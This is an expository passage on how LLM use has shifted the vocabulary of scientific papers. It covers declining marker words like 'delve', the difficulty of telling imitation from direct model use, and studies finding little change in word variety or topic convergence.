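In abstracts on the preprint site arXiv, "delve" and "intricate" became less frequent from about April 2024, just after researchers had drawn attention to such words as signs of AI use. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) argue that authors had started deleting these words, rather than that newer models had stopped favouring them. The decline began before the May release of GPT-4o, the new model that others had suggested as the cause. Use of "significant", which is too ordinary to arouse suspicion, kept rising.

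The timing is good evidence that authors started the decline in words like "delve", but newer models may have continued it. Notoriety also doesn't fully explain which words became less common, since "underscores" was on researchers' lists too and still became more common in 2025. Counting the same words in the output of successive models would help separate the two explanations. In either case, fewer uses of "delve" don't mean scientists are using models less.

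### Using a model or writing like one

Scientists who never use a model might pick up "underscore" from papers by people who do. Kobak and colleagues can't separate this from direct use, but they expect imitation to be much smaller and slower. The sudden rise in the use of hundreds of words supports this expectation, since a habit that spreads through reading should take longer to appear in print. The words also tend to occur together. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) found that 59.3% of the biomedical papers that used "delve" in 2024 also used "underscore". We would expect this overlap if a model had edited the whole paper, although long papers have more room for both words and someone could imitate several at once.

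Imitation becomes a bigger problem for these estimates as time passes, because the trend from before ChatGPT becomes a less reliable guide to how people would write now. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) first treats the excess as a minimum share of abstracts that depart from the old trend. Attributing that departure to models requires further assumptions. Holzwarth and colleagues also point out that some people now avoid the marker words, which would make the estimates too low, and say it is unclear whether avoidance or imitation has the larger effect.

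Vocabulary has changed a lot, but some other features of scientific writing seem not to have. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.5 million full papers from five disciplines. Of 14,484 common words, 796 surged after 2022, 71 rose and then dropped, and 199 declined, including "good" and "show". The researchers call these changes negligible beside the tens of millions of different words in the papers, but that total must include many names, rare terms and errors. About 7% of the common words they tested changed.

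Bekkerman and colleagues found no significant change in the variety of words within a paper in 2022. Papers in health and the life sciences seemed to become more alike in topic after 2022, as they might if models were narrowing researchers' ideas. But much of the similarity came from standard statements about licensing, data and authors' contributions, which journals had increasingly adopted. When the researchers removed 105 of these stock phrases, most of the apparent narrowing disappeared.
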